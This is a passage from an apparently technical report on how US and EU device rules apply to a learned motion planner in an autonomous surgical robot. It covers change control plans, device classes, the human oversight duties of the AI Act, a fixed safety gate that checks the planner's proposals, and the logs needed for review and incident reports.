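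The gate's log gives an earlier warning. If the planner heads for the wrong duct in 1 of 200 clips, the gate has to refuse about 15 such proposals in three months. If an update doubles the error rate, the number rises to about 30, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the log misses cases in which the surgeon also marked the wrong duct.

Many planners start from a foundation model that another company trained. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a confidential master file where the model's developer could describe it for reviewers. The device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The developer may change its model on its own schedule, so a surgical planner should run on a fixed local copy.

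### Updating the planner under a change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a planner could easily do so. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing* describes avoiding these repeat filings as the purpose of the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices.

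A plan has three parts, illustrated here for the clip applier:

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | New training recordings for the approach to the duct; the network's inputs, outputs and permitted task stay the same |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests with pass limits, and release procedure | Test anatomies that the team has never used for training; the old version stays available if the new one fails |
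| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Effects on refusals, alarm thresholds and the surgeon's attention |

Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could not, for example, add a new operation. A competitor cannot use the updated version as a predicate and must instead compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, which prevents a long series of small updates from lowering the standard.

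Some device types already include change control plans. A classification the FDA published in June 2026 covers imaging software "with Predetermined Change Control Plan". AdvaMed and Abbott asked the agency to prioritise general guidance on the plans, and AdvaMed wanted the AI guidance to match it, according to RAPS (2025).

Moon Surgical's Maestro robot holds the endoscope and instruments beside the patient, and its ScoPilot function uses machine learning to make the endoscope follow the surgeon's instrument. The company has a change control plan for ScoPilot, so it can update the function within limits it has agreed with the FDA.

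Instrument tracking suits such a plan well because engineers can mark the true position of the tip in thousands of recorded images and measure the error of each new version against it. If the camera drifts, the surgeon sees it at once and can correct it. A clip planner has neither advantage, because the quality of its motion only becomes clear when the robot moves, and a clip on the wrong duct can do harm before anyone notices.

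The main argument for letting a team retrain the planner under a preapproved plan while the gate stays fixed is that the gate's limits, such as the speed limit, apply to every version of the planner. The team can also rerun the same fault injection and bench tests on each version, with the pass criteria set in advance. Frequent updates also have a safety benefit, because a manufacturer that must file again for every correction may leave a known weakness in place for months.

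However, the fixed limits protect poorly against anatomical errors, which retraining could increase. Standard training metrics give little warning, as Yee and colleagues' retrained policy showed when it produced pivot violations in simulation. Parts of the gate may also depend on the planner, such as the alarm thresholds of a failure detector or the error bounds of a learned barrier filter. If these change with each update, the gate isn't fixed.

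The amount of testing is a further obstacle. If every new version needs about 600 error-free tests on different anatomies, monthly updates would take about 7,200 anatomies a year. Reusing the same ones is cheaper but lets the team gradually fit the planner to the test. Testing many candidate versions also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten versions each have an error rate at the limit and an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

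Only a narrow plan therefore seems defensible. It would cover the approach through free space to a site the surgeon has marked, with a fixed closing routine and unchanged gate thresholds. A new version that needed different thresholds or chose the duct would require a new submission. It is still unclear whether the FDA would accept even the narrow plan for a robot that moves by itself inside a patient.

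### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For a surgical robot, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. Software that drives a device belongs to the same class as the device, so the manufacturer cannot get the planner into a lower class by selling it separately. This legal class is distinct from the software safety class under IEC 62304.

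Teleoperated robots are generally in class IIb. A learned planner could move the robot to class III, which under the regulation covers treatment devices, such as closed-loop systems, with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they treat the patient. A planner that interprets the image and picks the duct comes close to this description. One that only moves the instrument to the surgeon's mark is easier to keep in class IIb.

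The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. The planner and any network that tracks the surgeon's mark for the gate would both qualify. A gate made only of rules written by engineers is probably not an AI system under the Act, but the medical device rules still apply to it.

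Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Each element has a counterpart in the clip example:

| The overseer must be able to | In the clip example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | The console shows who controls each instrument and why the robot has stopped |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | The surgeon marks the duct before seeing the planner's choice |
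| Interpret the output correctly | The console displays the target and the next second of the path |
| Disregard or override the output | The surgeon can take control at any time |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Releasing the pedal starts the fallback for the current step |

A requirement that the robot stop in a safe state is hard to meet in surgery, because a button that only cuts motor power does not always leave the instrument safe. The manufacturer needs a fallback for each step of the operation. Surgeons also often accept wrong suggestions, so the manufacturer would have to show that its console leads to better decisions, not just that a surgeon is watching the screen.

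The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the start of the EU AI Act's duties for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, have to comply from 2 December 2027.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission could instead add similar requirements through the medical device rules. Designing for human oversight and logging makes sense either way for a robot that will take years to reach the market, because both also support the safety argument under the existing regulation.

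The AI Act treats planned updates much as the US plan does. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. The Medical Device Regulation still applies, however, and the notified body may have to approve a change that affects safety or performance. A planner update that fits an FDA plan could therefore wait for approval in Europe, and US and European hospitals might run different versions.

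### What this implies for the gate's position and records

These rules favour a gate outside the planner service. If both are part of one program, every retrained planner comes with a new copy of the safety function, and a reviewer has no fixed part to rely on. If the gate has its own processor, files and version number, a change control plan can list exactly what stays the same. The plan should freeze the message format and the planner's output rate as well as the gate's code, because a planner that sends chunks every 600 ms instead of every 300 ms changes the observation age even if the gate's code stays the same.

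The limits should be kept in a separate file under the gate's version control, so that changing the 3 mm tolerance around the mark is recorded as a change to the gate, even if an engineer edits only one number. Learned components, such as the tracker, should be in the server layer, where the team can document them as AI systems. The setpoint layer and the safety processor can then remain conventional software. The surgeon's stop signal should go directly to these two lower layers, so that it works whatever the planner and the server are doing.

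The log has to let a reviewer reconstruct each decision:

| Record | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|
| Versions of the planner, gate and limits, with a hash of each file | Whether an update stayed within the authorised plan |
| Every proposed chunk, with the gate's decision and reason | Whether refusals changed after an update |
| The surgeon's marks, approvals and pedal signal | What the surgeon authorised |
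| The endoscope video, with capture times | Whether the target was the right duct |
| Measured tip positions and stops | Whether the robot did what the gate allowed |
| Takeovers and conversions to manual surgery | How much of the success was due to the surgeon |

Ten minutes of autonomous motion produces about 440 MB of data, which is easy to store. The 2,000 or so chunks take up 4 MB at 2 kB each, tip positions at 1 kHz add 60 MB at 100 bytes per sample, and video at 5 megabits per second adds 375 MB. The AI Act requires providers and hospitals to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Bile duct injuries can be discovered much later than that, so a manufacturer should agree on a longer period with hospitals and settle how to protect the patients' data.

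Manufacturers also need records of the gate's decisions for incident reports, because without them nobody could tell whether the gate or the surgeon stopped a dangerous motion. In the US, a manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The EU has a similar duty for serious incidents, with a general limit of 15 days. If the planner commands a motion toward the main bile duct and the gate blocks it, the gate has worked as designed, and the event is arguably not a malfunction. If the gate lets the motion through and the surgeon stops it, the patient is also unharmed, but the gate has failed and the manufacturer probably has to report it.
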